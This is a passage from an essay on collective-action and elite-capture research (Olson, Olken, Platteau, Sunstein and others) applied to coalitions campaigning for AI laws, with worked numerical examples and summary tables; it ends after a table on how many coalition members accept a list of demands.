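Oliver and colleagues matched the two patterns to episodes in the American civil-rights movement. In 1954, lawyers from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a few willing plaintiffs won the Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, but the Montgomery bus boycott needed mass participation. AI campaigns divide in a similar way. Three authors and their lawyers obtained the Bartz settlement for everyone in the class, whereas a strike by three screenwriters in 2023 would have put little pressure on the Hollywood studios. A few committed people can therefore win some AI disputes by themselves, but passing a law requires a majority, so they usually have to bring in others.

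### Spreading the work across more people

Oliver and Marwell accepted that large groups are at a disadvantage when members must divide the benefit. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), the economists Esteban and Ray showed that a large group can win more often even then, provided that extra effort becomes more and more of a burden for each member. The 20th hour of volunteering in a week, for example, is a greater burden for most people than the first.

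In this model, several groups compete for different outcomes, and a group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Members of a group are identical, and each chooses her effort based only on her own costs and benefits, so free riding is possible. The main quantity is the elasticity of marginal cost, α = a·v″(a)/v′(a), where v(a) is a member's cost of supplying effort a. It is 0 if every hour of effort costs the same, and 1 if costs are quadratic, meaning that twice as many hours cost four times as much.

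The other quantity, θ, is the share of each member's benefit that doesn't shrink as the group grows. It is 0 for money that members divide and 1 for a right that they all enjoy in full. A group's chance of winning rises with its size if α is greater than 1 − θ. For the right, this only requires that each extra unit of effort cost more than the last, while for the money, the total cost of effort has to rise faster than quadratically.

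The formulas give the following chances for a group of 400 people competing with a group of 100, if the two prizes are equally valuable.

| Cost of effort | Winners divide the prize | Every winner enjoys it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour costs the same (α = 0) | 20% | 50% |
| Quadratic (α = 1) | 50% | 67% |
| Cubic (α = 2) | 61% | 72% |

*Chance that the group of 400 wins.*

The top left cell is Olson's case, in which the small group wins four times out of five. The larger group does better further down the table because 400 people can each work one hour to do what would take 100 people four hours each. Winning more often doesn't necessarily leave its members better off, because if they divide the prize, each can expect less than a member of the smaller group.

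Esteban and Ray thought that the burden of contributing rises most steeply for people without much money, who contribute time and have only 24 hours in a day. A rich group can hire lobbyists, and may find the last dollar little harder to give than the first. They therefore expected large groups in fights over programmes such as welfare and job training, and small ones in fights over taxes and tariffs. By this reasoning, parents who campaign for AI rules in their evenings have more to gain from recruiting other parents than a technology company has from recruiting other companies.

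The model also assumes that the first few minutes of effort are almost no burden, so every member does at least a little. Real supporters have to learn that a bill exists and find out whom to contact, and many never do either. Because the model treats the members of each group as identical, it also leaves out the critical mass. It therefore weakens Olson's claim about group size but doesn't show that differences among members help.

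### Experiments with groups of up to 100

For decades, economists have run laboratory experiments on whether people contribute to collective goods, but nearly always with groups of ten or fewer, because laboratories have few seats. In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) tested larger groups by linking laboratories at four German universities over the internet. Students saw a silent video feed of the other rooms, so they could check that the other players were real.

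Each student received €1.20 in every round and decided how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot. Each member of the group, including those who had put in nothing, then received a fixed sum for every euro in the pot. In one version, with groups of 100, that sum was 4 cents. A student who contributed a euro lost 96 cents, while the other 99 students gained €3.96 in total. The same students played together for ten rounds, learned the average contribution after each one and took home what they had earned.

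| Group size | Return to each member per €1 | Contributed in round 1 | Contributed in round 10 | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 cents | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 2 cents | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 4 cents | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 2 cents | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 4 cents | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

*Share of their money that students contributed in the linked laboratories. Eight groups played each version.*

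Weimann and colleagues read Olson as predicting that large groups with small individual returns would contribute almost nothing. The groups they studied contributed between a tenth and a quarter of their money, and groups of 100 gave slightly more than groups of 60. Raising the individual return from 2 cents to 4 increased contributions by more than two-thirds, a far larger effect than that of group size.

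The groups of 100 with the 4-cent return gave somewhat less than the groups of 8. The difference was not statistically significant, but with eight groups on each side, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The groups of 100 with the 2-cent return gave half as much as the groups of 8.

Weimann and colleagues suggested that people contribute when they can easily see that everyone gains from cooperating. They measured this by how far each member's return exceeds 1/N, the point at which a group of N people gets back exactly what it puts in. A euro in the pot was worth €1.20 to a group of 60 with the 2-cent return, but €4 to a group of 100 with the 4-cent return. They developed this explanation after seeing the first results, then tested it with new combinations of group size and return and reported that the new results supported it. The tests included 5,160 students in total. If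 they are right, campaigners for an AI law should probably spend more effort explaining what everyone would gain from it and worry less about how many people would free ride.

The results were less encouraging by the last round, when the large groups were contributing between 3% and 8% of their money. Contributions also fell in the small groups, but by less. The decline matters because campaigns for laws last much longer than a 90-minute experiment. Weimann and colleagues also discussed an earlier experiment in which one group of 40, with a 3-cent return and cash payments, had stopped contributing altogether by the tenth round.

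These experiments show that people in large groups don't immediately give up on cooperation, which counts against Olson's strongest claim about size. They don't refute his milder claim, because every group fell well short of what would have been best for it. They don't test critical-mass theory, because all the students in a group had the same amount of money and the same return, so none was in the position of the developer with 50 houses.

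### What varied backing tells lawmakers

A legislator choosing which bills to push wants to know which can pass. If groups that usually disagree support the same bill, she may infer that they have already settled some of the objections she would otherwise face later. In her book *Strange Bedfellows*, Robin Phinney argued that diverse partners make a coalition's message more persuasive. The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz added that the partners can reach different legislators, because each matters in different districts.

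Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, measured this variety for bills in Congress. He used records of interest groups' public positions on the bills and sorted the groups by the industry, cause or social identity they represented. His measure, *net interest diversity*, is the variety among a bill's supporters minus the variety among its opponents. A bill that hospitals, unions and churches support and only insurers oppose would score well, even if more organisations opposed it than supported it.

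He then looked at whether congressional committees took up the bills, which doesn't happen to most bills. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, he reported results for more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to amend a bill or send it to the full chamber if its supporters were more varied, a difference he called substantial. Large coalitions did worse than small ones, other things being equal. Campaign contributions made no detectable difference.

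*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) found that more varied lobbying coalitions were significantly more successful on issues where many other advocates were lobbying, but less successful on issues that attracted few advocates. The study followed 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It compared how far each coalition got the policy it wanted with how varied its members' interests were, for example whether it combined business associations with non-governmental organisations.

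Junk explained this by weighing the benefits of variety among members against its drawbacks. Policymakers worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, so they value wide support more. Coalition members also have a stronger reason to overcome their differences when they face competition. On an issue that draws little attention, members still have to negotiate with unfamiliar partners, but policymakers care less about how wide the support is.

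US federal agencies may respond to variety within a coalition differently from legislators. When an agency proposes a rule, it has to invite public comments, which groups often sign jointly. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but not those of coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business interests.

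In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, Dwidar also studied groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. She looked at their advocacy for people who are disadvantaged in more than one way, such as poor women. Working in a coalition did not by itself make this advocacy more influential. Coalitions had more influence when they combined different kinds of organisation and when they had more money.

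### Whether variety causes success

None of these studies shows that adding an unlikely partner makes a coalition more likely to win. Groups choose which bills to support, and many prefer to back a likely winner. If a committee chair tells lobbyists that she plans to take up a bill, a wide range of groups may endorse it because they expect it to advance. The bill would then have varied supporters and a high chance of success even if the chair never looked at who had endorsed it.

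The content of the bill could also explain both the variety of its supporters and its passage. A modest reporting requirement offends fewer people than a ban, so it attracts a wider range of supporters and passes more easily. Its sponsors may have weakened it to win those supporters over. Variety would then be a sign that the coalition was asking for little. Comparing coalitions of the same size, or with the same campaign contributions, doesn't remove this problem. Researchers would have to compare bills that propose equally difficult changes.

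Lorenz also counts all groups that took the same public position on a bill as a "coalition", whether or not they worked together. His results are therefore better evidence about how committees respond to varied support than about whether groups should form alliances. Dwidar's jointly signed comments come closer to coalitions that act together on a demand. Committee consideration is also only an early step, and most bills that get that far don't become law.

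An experiment could test causation more directly. Researchers could show legislative staff the same bill with different, randomly chosen lists of supporters and ask which they would recommend. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) describes a similar study, in which congressional staffers took part in simulated lobbying on health policy and the researcher varied whether the lobbying coalition was credible. That design tests credibility rather than variety, although varied membership might be one reason staff find a coalition credible.

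The evidence tentatively supports seeking varied partners in AI campaigns. Many groups lobby on AI in Washington, so Junk's results would favour varied coalitions on the most contested questions, such as preemption, but might not for a technical standard that few lobbyists follow. LegBranch also reports that varied support was more closely linked to success when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. One such period in Lorenz's data is the Congress of 2007 and 2008, when Democrats held both houses under a Republican president.

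The letter from 26 attorneys general, who belong to different parties but hold the same kind of office, is harder to assess. Dwidar's results suggest that an agency would give their bipartisanship little weight, but they were writing to Congress, where it might matter more. Even the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws doesn't show whether the variety of its opponents changed anyone's mind.

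### Differences in stakes and differences in aims

Olson, however, expected groups of similar people to form more easily, because they can agree on what they want without long negotiations. He was probably right about people who want different things. But people who want the same thing can still differ in how much they stand to gain, and that need not slow them down. The developer and the other homeowners all want the school to stay open, so they have little to settle except who pays. If half the residents wanted to keep the school and half wanted the city to turn it into a clinic, they could argue for months before anyone hired a lawyer, even if each household had exactly $20,000 at stake.

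Both differences appear in campaigns about AI and children. A foundation that gives $1 million and a parent who gives $10 can support the same bill without negotiating. But more money would not settle the dispute between Fairplay and the Electronic Frontier Foundation over age checks. The two groups could leave age checks out of a joint demand or campaign separately. The joint demand would have more varied backing, but Fairplay would give up something it wants.

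Differences in stakes therefore help a coalition gather the resources to act, while differences in aims make agreement harder. Junk's results fit this account, because varied coalitions did better only where the advantage of wide support outweighed that difficulty. Heaney and Leifeld argued in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may also contribute more to a coalition with partners from both parties if they take that mix as a sign that it will win.

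Oliver and colleagues pointed out that unequal stakes help most when the people who would gain the most also have the resources to act. Large record companies have valuable catalogues to protect from AI training and the lawyers to do it. A warehouse worker under constant AI surveillance may care just as much about limits on monitoring but have little money or free time. The differences among members don't help her unless a union or a donor steps in.

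A member with a large stake can also have a different aim from the others. The developer needs the school to stay open only until he has sold his 50 houses. If the school board offers to postpone the closure for a year, he may accept, and his neighbours will have to find another way to pay the lawyer.

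## The view that the strongest members take over

The developer with 50 houses could save the school for the whole neighbourhood, but he would also choose the lawyer, instruct her and decide when to settle. Critics of *elite capture*, in which the best-placed members of a shared programme take its benefits or control its agenda, expect him to use that position for himself. They can accept that a group needs members with unusual money or skill to get started, but they object to those members deciding what the group does next.

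Economists developed the idea largely to explain why aid for poor villages ended up with village leaders. In *Elite Capture* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò applied it to social movements.

### How a few members come to run a coalition

Imagine that a parents' group, a teachers' union and a software company campaign together for a law on AI in schools. The company has a full-time lobbyist in the state capital. The parents have jobs elsewhere, so the lobbyist is often the only person who comes to every meeting.

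Attendance can be lopsided even at meetings that are open to everyone. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied meetings in Javanese villages, where people consider it rude to come without an invitation and the village head usually sends the invitations. About 48 of roughly 2,500 adults came to the average meeting. Half of the attendees were ordinary villagers with no official post or informal leadership role, but they made up fewer than one in eight of the speakers.

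The people who attend also write the text. *Elite capture through information distortion*, by Platteau, Somville and Wahhaj (2014), models a village elite that chooses which project to propose to a donor who knows little about the village. If the leaders own lorries, for example, they may ask for a road when most families need a well, and the donor will see only a plausible request from a poor village. In the schools campaign, the lobbyist's first draft might let companies keep pupils' data "to improve the product". The parents can object only if they notice the phrase and understand it.

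Outsiders then treat the same few people as speaking for everyone else. According to Platteau's *Monitoring Elite Capture in Community-Driven Development* (2004), local leaders often present their own interests as the community's, in language that donors like to hear. Táíwò saw a similar danger in activists who try to be inclusive by deferring to whichever member of a disadvantaged group is present. Education and money help determine who is present, so that person may have little in common with the rest of the group.

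Finally, the leading members decide what counts as success. If the schools bill passes, the company can announce a victory, though the parents may have wanted their children to spend less time with chatbots. Táíwò drew on another philosopher, C. Thi Nguyen, who described how people come to pursue a simple score instead of the richer aim it stood for. A coalition can make the same mistake by counting the bills passed.

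The strongest members can take over without planning to. The lobbyist may sincerely want a good law and do most of the work because nobody else has the time. Táíwò thought that capture usually results from the way institutions distribute time, money and attention, but that poorer members could stay in charge while working with better-placed allies. One of his examples was Flint, Michigan, where residents recruited outside scientists to help prove that their tap water was contaminated.

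### An election with one organised class

*Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2000) models how capture could happen in an election between two parties. Informed voters compare what the parties' policies would do for them, while uninformed voters respond to campaign spending. Richer people are more likely to be informed. Some of the rich also fund a lobby, which gives money to parties that adopt policies it likes. A party therefore has reason to please the rich both for their votes and for the money to win over uninformed voters.

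Each party chooses its policy as if some people's welfare counted for more than others'. A poor person's weight is αp, the share of poor people who are informed, and a middle-income person's weight is αm, the same share for the middle-income group. A rich person's weight is αr + ℓχG, where αr is the informed share of the rich, ℓ is the share of the rich who pay for the lobby, χ is the effectiveness of campaign money, and G is the party's chance of winning. The effectiveness of campaign money is proportional to the share of voters who are uninformed.

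Suppose that half the population is poor, 40% has a middle income and 10% is rich, and that 40%, 60% and 80% of these classes, respectively, are informed. Then 48% of all voters are uninformed. Suppose also that χ equals that share, that half the rich pay for the lobby, and that the party has an even chance of winning. A rich person's weight is then 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.92, which is 2.3 times the poor person's weight of 0.4. If the informed share of the poor rises from 40% to 60%, the ratio falls to about 1.5, because more of the poor vote on policy and money can sway fewer voters. If everybody were informed, all the weights would be equal.

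Bardhan and Mookherjee assumed that only the rich have a lobby. Their model shows how an organised class gains influence, but it can't show that only the rich will organise. A union or a parents' group that raised campaign money would gain influence in the same way.

The model also bears on whether states or Congress should regulate AI. James Madison argued in 1787 that a faction can take over a small government more easily than a large one. Bardhan and Mookherjee found reasons for and against this. Local elites may be better organised, and the national press helps keep voters informed about national politics. But a national party can move its money to the districts with the most uninformed voters, which makes a lobby's contributions more valuable to the party. *Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments* (Bardhan and Mookherjee 1999), a longer version of the work, concluded that giving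 power to local governments tends to increase capture in very unequal districts and reduce it in more equal ones. The theory can't settle whether an industry would find Congress or the state legislatures easier to capture.

### A village leader and his donor

Platteau describes a European aid organisation that began working with a village association in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, in the late 1990s. A young schoolteacher, the son of a local chief, had founded the association. The Europeans spent two years helping it set priorities and improve its procedures before releasing any money for projects. Then the association's accountant and two active members helped them discover that the founder had falsified accounts and inflated invoices.

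The Europeans asked the association to punish the founder. Its general assembly re-elected him instead, and the accountant lost his job. Members said "everybody around him benefited from the project" and a leader could expect to benefit more. The founder admitted taking the money and thought he had earned it, though the Europeans were already paying him a comfortable salary.

Platteau and Gaspart (2003), in *The Risk of Resource Misappropriation in Community-Driven Development*, explained the members' loyalty with a bargaining game. Suppose a donor offers $100,000 to any village that forms an association, and a leader proposes to keep $90,000. If the members refuse, nobody gets anything, so they accept the remaining $10,000. In laboratory versions of this game, people often reject very low offers out of anger, so members may have more power than the theory implies. But the Sahelian villagers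 weren't angry, because they credited the founder with bringing them the aid.

A donor can improve the members' share by paying in instalments and checking what happened to each payment before making the next, which gives the leader a reason to pass more of the money on. This works only if the donor can detect fraud and the leader has no other donor to turn to. Platteau and Gaspart warned that agencies in a hurry to show results weaken the arrangement. Platteau added that aid agencies won't control capture if their own funders punish them for reporting failures.

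Platteau accepted that leaders don't always cheat. Followers also sometimes stop them from cheating. Thomas, Twyman and Liverman described two aid projects in rural Mozambique where elites contributed in varied ways and ordinary villagers monitored and restrained their leaders.

### Audits and open meetings in 608 villages

Olken tested two ways of restraining leaders in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road. A typical village had received about $8,800 from a national programme, more than the village government's usual annual budget. Local officials could steal some of the money by billing for gravel that never arrived, or for work that villagers had done without pay.

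Olken raised the chance of a government audit from about 4% to 100% in randomly chosen areas and told the villages there in advance. The auditors would also read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Separately, he gave randomly chosen villages 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms, which the research team summarised at the meetings.

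After the villages finished building, engineers dug samples from each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and wages. Olken then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand blows off the truck even when everyone is honest, so his team built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

| What the village received | Change in missing spending (percentage points) | p-value |
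|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5 | 0.06 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | 0.56 |
| Invitations and comment forms, handed out by neighbourhood heads | +2.5 | 0.48 |
| Invitations and comment forms, handed out through schools | −7.0 | 0.09 |

*Olken's estimates for the main road costs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the measure had no effect.*

Audits reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%. The estimate varies with the statistical method, but Olken put the overall effect at about eight percentage points. He also estimated that the audits were worth more than they cost.

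The invitations brought in more ordinary villagers but had little effect on total theft. They reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but left missing materials unchanged, and materials made up about two-thirds of road spending. Olken attributed the difference between wages and materials to free riding. A labourer who exposes the theft of his own wages may get them back, but if he exposes the theft of materials, everyone shares the benefit of thicker gravel.

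The comment forms provide the clearest evidence of capture. They seem to have reduced theft when children took them home from school, but not when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The forms the heads handed out also had more favourable ratings, although more money was missing in those villages. The heads had probably given them to the project's supporters. A coalition that surveys its members through their existing leaders could have the same problem.

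Audits also had gaps, since the auditors examined accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, close and distant relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Officials may have switched from one way of profiting to another, though Olken couldn't rule out that they trusted their relatives to work harder.

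A later analysis of the same data gives more support to public participation. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) found that invitations and comment forms reduced missing spending by 8 to 10 percentage points in villages where an audit was not certain, about as much as the audits did. They made almost no difference in audited villages, where people attended and spoke less, perhaps because they expected the auditors to do the work. The working paper divides the villages into smaller groups than the experiment was designed for, so its result is less reliable than Olken's main finding. If it holds up, open meetings are a reasonable substitute where no independent auditor is available.

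### How much village elites diverted

Even where elites divert something, the amount may be small. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, measured it in 400 other Indonesian villages, where the government was expanding a programme of cash payments to very poor families. In half the villages, officials chose the recipients by checking households' possessions and other signs of poverty. In the other half, a local meeting ranked households from richest to poorest. Some of these meetings were open to everyone, and others only to five to eight invited local leaders.

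Alatas and colleagues found that households related to formal leaders, such as village officials, were slightly less likely to receive the new payments than other households with the same living standard. Restricting meetings to leaders made no detectable difference, although leaders' families should have done best at those meetings if leaders steer benefits to themselves whenever they can.

Three older programmes showed some capture. Formal leaders and their relatives were 3 to 8 percentage points more likely to receive benefits than equally poor neighbours. But informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, and their relatives were 6 to 7 points less likely to receive them. Alatas and colleagues (2013), in an earlier version of the paper, found that the formal leaders' advantage arose when benefits were handed out rather than when lists were drawn up.

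Even the largest advantage did little harm to the poor as a whole. Formal leaders' families made up at most 15% of the population and were only 9% richer than others, so the money they diverted mostly went to people nearly as poor as those who should have had it. In the health insurance programme, where capture was greatest, 42% of households received benefits. Multiplying the leaders' share of the population (0.15) by their relative advantage (0.08/0.42) and by their extra income (0.09) gives about 0.003, so capture made the average recipient only about 0.3% richer than she would otherwise have been.

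Alatas and colleagues also estimated how much each programme improved welfare, giving more weight to money that reached the poorest. They compared this with the most it could have achieved with perfect information about who was poor. Ending formal leaders' advantage would have narrowed the gap by about half a percentage point on average. Collecting better data on households' possessions would have narrowed it more than 20 times as much.

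These results count against strong versions of the elite-capture view, which hold that leaders take most of what they handle and that programmes should bypass them. Leaders who know their neighbours can be useful, and excluding them may do more harm than letting them take a share. In an AI coalition, a confused bill or an inexperienced staff could similarly do more damage than a self-interested member.

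But the study measured only who received benefits. It would not detect an official who kept some of the subsidised rice before distributing the rest, and Olken cites evidence that the share of rice that went missing from an Indonesian food programme was about as large as the share of the money for roads that did. Village leaders also did not decide what the cash programme was for, whereas coalition members decide what a bill is for when they write it. And the leaders were not much richer than everyone else, while a large AI company may have thousands of times as much money as the parents' group it campaigns with.

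### When an industry wants to be regulated

Regulatory capture was a concern long before AI. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keep out competitors. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Each airline gained a great deal from this, but each passenger lost too little on a ticket to have a reason to organise.

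Stigler thought that regulation generally serves the regulated industry. The airlines soon provided a counterexample when Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares, although most large airlines had opposed the idea. Ernesto Dal Bó's review of the research, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), is more cautious. Officials may go easy on an industry because they depend on it for information or hope to work in it later. But officials who want an industry job may also be strict, to show how well they know the business, and the evidence on such career moves is mixed.

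Captured rules can also have sincere supporters. Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought it wrong to drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws removed their legal competition for the day. The two groups never had to meet, since the Baptists argued for the laws in public and politicians could please the bootleggers without admitting it.

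Such an alliance shaped the details of American air-pollution law in the 1970s. Environmental groups and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states both supported requiring new power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. The requirement covered even stations that burned cleaner western coal, so power companies had less reason to switch to it. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that the requirement cost far more than a simple limit on emissions and could leave the air dirtier in some places.

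### An audit rule that helps a large firm

A safety rule for AI could benefit both the public and a dominant company. Suppose every AI developer must pay $2 million a year for an independent audit. A large firm with revenue of $4 billion would barely notice the expense. A small rival with revenue of $10 million and a profit of $1.5 million would lose $500,000 a year and close. If the large firm picks up $6 million of the rival's annual business and keeps half as profit, it gains $3 million a year, or $1 million after paying for its own audit.

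Suppose also that audits prevent an expected $50 million of harm a year from the large firm's systems and $1 million from the small firm's. A safety group has good reason to support the rule. But an exemption for small firms would preserve $50 million of the $51 million benefit and keep the rival in business. The large firm would then pay for its audit and gain no customers, so it would prefer the rule without the exemption and could defend that preference on safety grounds.

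The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, thinks that AI rules are especially prone to this. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere but argues that their warnings help established firms justify rules that would raise their rivals' costs. If those firms succeeded, much of the current competition could be lost. By R Street's account, the lead in AI has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices for AI models of a given quality have fallen by around 80% since 2023. R Street also notes that entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market have little political influence. They are a latent group in Olson's sense, and coalitions are unlikely to invite them.

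This is a good argument for reading the details of a safety bill closely, but a weaker argument for having no bill. The audit rule in the example prevents $51 million of harm, and a badly designed rule may still be better than none. R Street would rely more on private bodies such as insurers and rating agencies, which it expects to lose business if their judgements prove unreliable. But before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top grades to many securities that later failed. Customers also have little reason to pay more for an AI system that is safer for strangers.

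### Established professions and new technology

Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson extended his theory of groups to whole economies. He argued that stable countries gradually accumulate *distributional coalitions*, such as cartels, trade associations and professional bodies, which try to win a larger share of the country's income for their members. Each coalition serves only a small part of the population, so it has little reason to care about the damage it does to the rest.

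If a professional body's members earn 1% of the national income, they bear about 1% of any loss to the economy. A rule that brings them $1 million is therefore worth having for them unless it costs the country more than $100 million. If they earned a third of the national income, they would stop supporting the rule once it cost the country more than $3 million. Olson therefore thought that very broad organisations do less damage than narrow ones. He also expected narrow groups to slow the adoption of new technologies that threatened their members' incomes.

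Olson used the theory to explain why West Germany and Japan grew faster than Britain after 1945. Dictatorship, war and occupation had destroyed many such groups in West Germany and Japan, while those in Britain had survived. But West Germany and Japan also had ruined industries to rebuild and could copy American methods, so they would probably have grown quickly anyway. Associations are also not always a burden. Robert Putnam found in *Making Democracy Work* (1993) that the Italian regions with more clubs and societies had better regional governments.

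Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House, makes a similar argument about AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He worries more about lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and others whose work AI could replace. These groups have every right to defend their interests, he writes, but a central AI regulator would be a "legal chokepoint" where all of them could press for restrictions. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work.

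Ball would leave these conflicts to elected legislators, who have to answer publicly for their decisions. He proposes that several competing private bodies set safety standards for the most advanced systems, and that the government authorise and oversee those bodies. A developer that chose to meet one body's standards would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its systems.

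Ball is right that a regulator with power over every use of AI would attract lobbyists from every affected profession. But professions lobby legislatures too, and his example of a rule on licensed review comes from a bill in the Nevada Senate. He concedes that the danger exists under any arrangement and argues only that a central regulator makes it worse. There can also be honest reasons for rules like the one in the Nevada bill. A doctor who checks an AI system's diagnosis protects her income, but she may also catch a mistake that would have harmed the patient.

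### Telling capture from compromise

Members of a coalition rarely all get what they want, so a change that suits the strongest member doesn't prove capture. The weaker members' consent doesn't rule it out either. The Sahelian villagers preferred their leader's terms to having no aid, but they would have preferred almost any terms to no aid. A more informative comparison is with what they could have had under a different leader, or if all of them had seen the accounts.

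Suppose the software company in the schools campaign objects to a clause that would make it delete pupils' data after a year. The parents and teachers discuss how much the clause matters to them, then give it up once the company agrees to support a ban on selling the data. The company had to offer them something because they could have campaigned without it, so this is a compromise even if the company gained more.

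Now suppose the lobbyist quietly redefines "pupil data" so that the clause covers almost nothing, and the parents find out after the governor has signed the bill. The company may gain no more than it did from the compromise, but this time the other members didn't know what they were giving up, had no chance to refuse and got nothing in return.

Researchers can look for such differences in a campaign's records. Successive drafts may show who proposed a change and whether anyone else discussed it. Statements from before the groups joined forces show what each wanted at the time. A group that changes its position may have learned something, so its stated reasons also matter.

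With a rule like the $2 million audit, researchers can also watch how the large firm responds to a proposal to exempt small developers. If the exemption would barely reduce safety and the firm withdraws its support, it was probably counting on the rule to burden its rivals. If the small developers' systems are as dangerous as its own, the firm has a good reason to object, and the safety group should object too.

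## The view that coalitions form around narrow concerns

The parents, teachers and software company in the schools campaign could probably agree that selling pupils' data should be banned. They would find it much harder to agree on how long children should spend with chatbots, or on what schools are for. Advocates of narrow demands argue that groups with clashing values can act together if the demand is specific, the harm is easy to see, and each group can support the demand for its own reasons.

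The parents may care about privacy, the teachers may not want outsiders profiling their classes, and the company may not sell data while its competitors do. None of them has to persuade the others to share their reasons. Differences in aims slow coalitions down, and a narrow demand keeps most of those differences out of the negotiation, though it doesn't remove them.

### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

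In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on a particular measure but disagree about the reasons for it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans owe something to nature, because ecosystems depend on those species, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

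His most detailed case is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence detailed enough to calculate such sentences. The commission mostly settled on the average sentences judges had given in the past, which its members could accept without agreeing on what punishment is for.

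Sunstein warned that agreement doesn't make a rule good. A rule that nobody under 20 can work would be unjust and wasteful even if everyone agreed on what it meant. The past criminal sentences that the commission copied may have reflected judges' ignorance or prejudice.

People can also agree on a principle and leave the details open. Legislators who disagree about how strictly to regulate an industry sometimes tell an agency to require a "margin of safety" and let the agency decide how wide it should be. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) considered agreement on abstract phrases crucial to writing constitutions and agreement on particular practices crucial to living under them. A coalition trying to pass an AI bill must agree on particulars. If its members agree only that AI should be "safe", they will start arguing when they begin drafting the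 bill.

Sunstein was writing mostly about judges, who have many cases to decide, little time and no mandate from voters to impose a philosophy. He accepted that citizens and politicians may argue from grand theories, and that such theories helped drive the New Deal and the women's movement. So his account explains how narrow agreements are possible in politics, but doesn't show that they achieve more than broad ones.

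### Present harms and future risks

Some AI policy researchers have proposed agreements of this kind between people who worry about today's AI systems and people who worry about much more capable ones. They think such agreements are suitable when nobody will settle a disagreement soon but somebody has to act anyway.

People concerned with present harms and people concerned with the distant future might both support a rule that limits AI tools for manipulating public opinion. The first group might support it because companies and governments already use such tools on citizens, and the second because a government with much better tools could make its own values permanent. The same researchers also suggest joint work on military AI, disinformation and when scientists should hold back research that others could misuse.

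The historical model for this view is the group of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. They kept to concrete policy goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. But they also shared a theory of how nuclear deterrence worked, so their success is better evidence that a united message works than that people who disagree deeply can cooperate.

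The proposal's supporters admit that an agreement may collapse without warning because nobody has examined what it depends on. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. If the drafting is careless, the two camps may endorse "responsible AI development" instead of a certificate that requires particular tests. That would be the worst outcome, since they would have stopped debating their principles without gaining a policy. The supporters therefore recommend such agreements only as a stopgap, and only to people who already think that AI policy is urgent.

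### Why specific demands are easier to agree on

A short list of demands gives coalition members less to disagree about. Suppose six groups are considering a coalition, and each accepts any one demand with probability 0.9. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all six groups accept one demand is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Five demands need 30 acceptances, and the chance of getting all of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04.

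| Number of demands | Chance that all six groups accept the list | Chance that at least five do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 89% |
| 2 | 28% | 68% |
| 3 | 15% | 48% |
| 5 | 4% | 22% |

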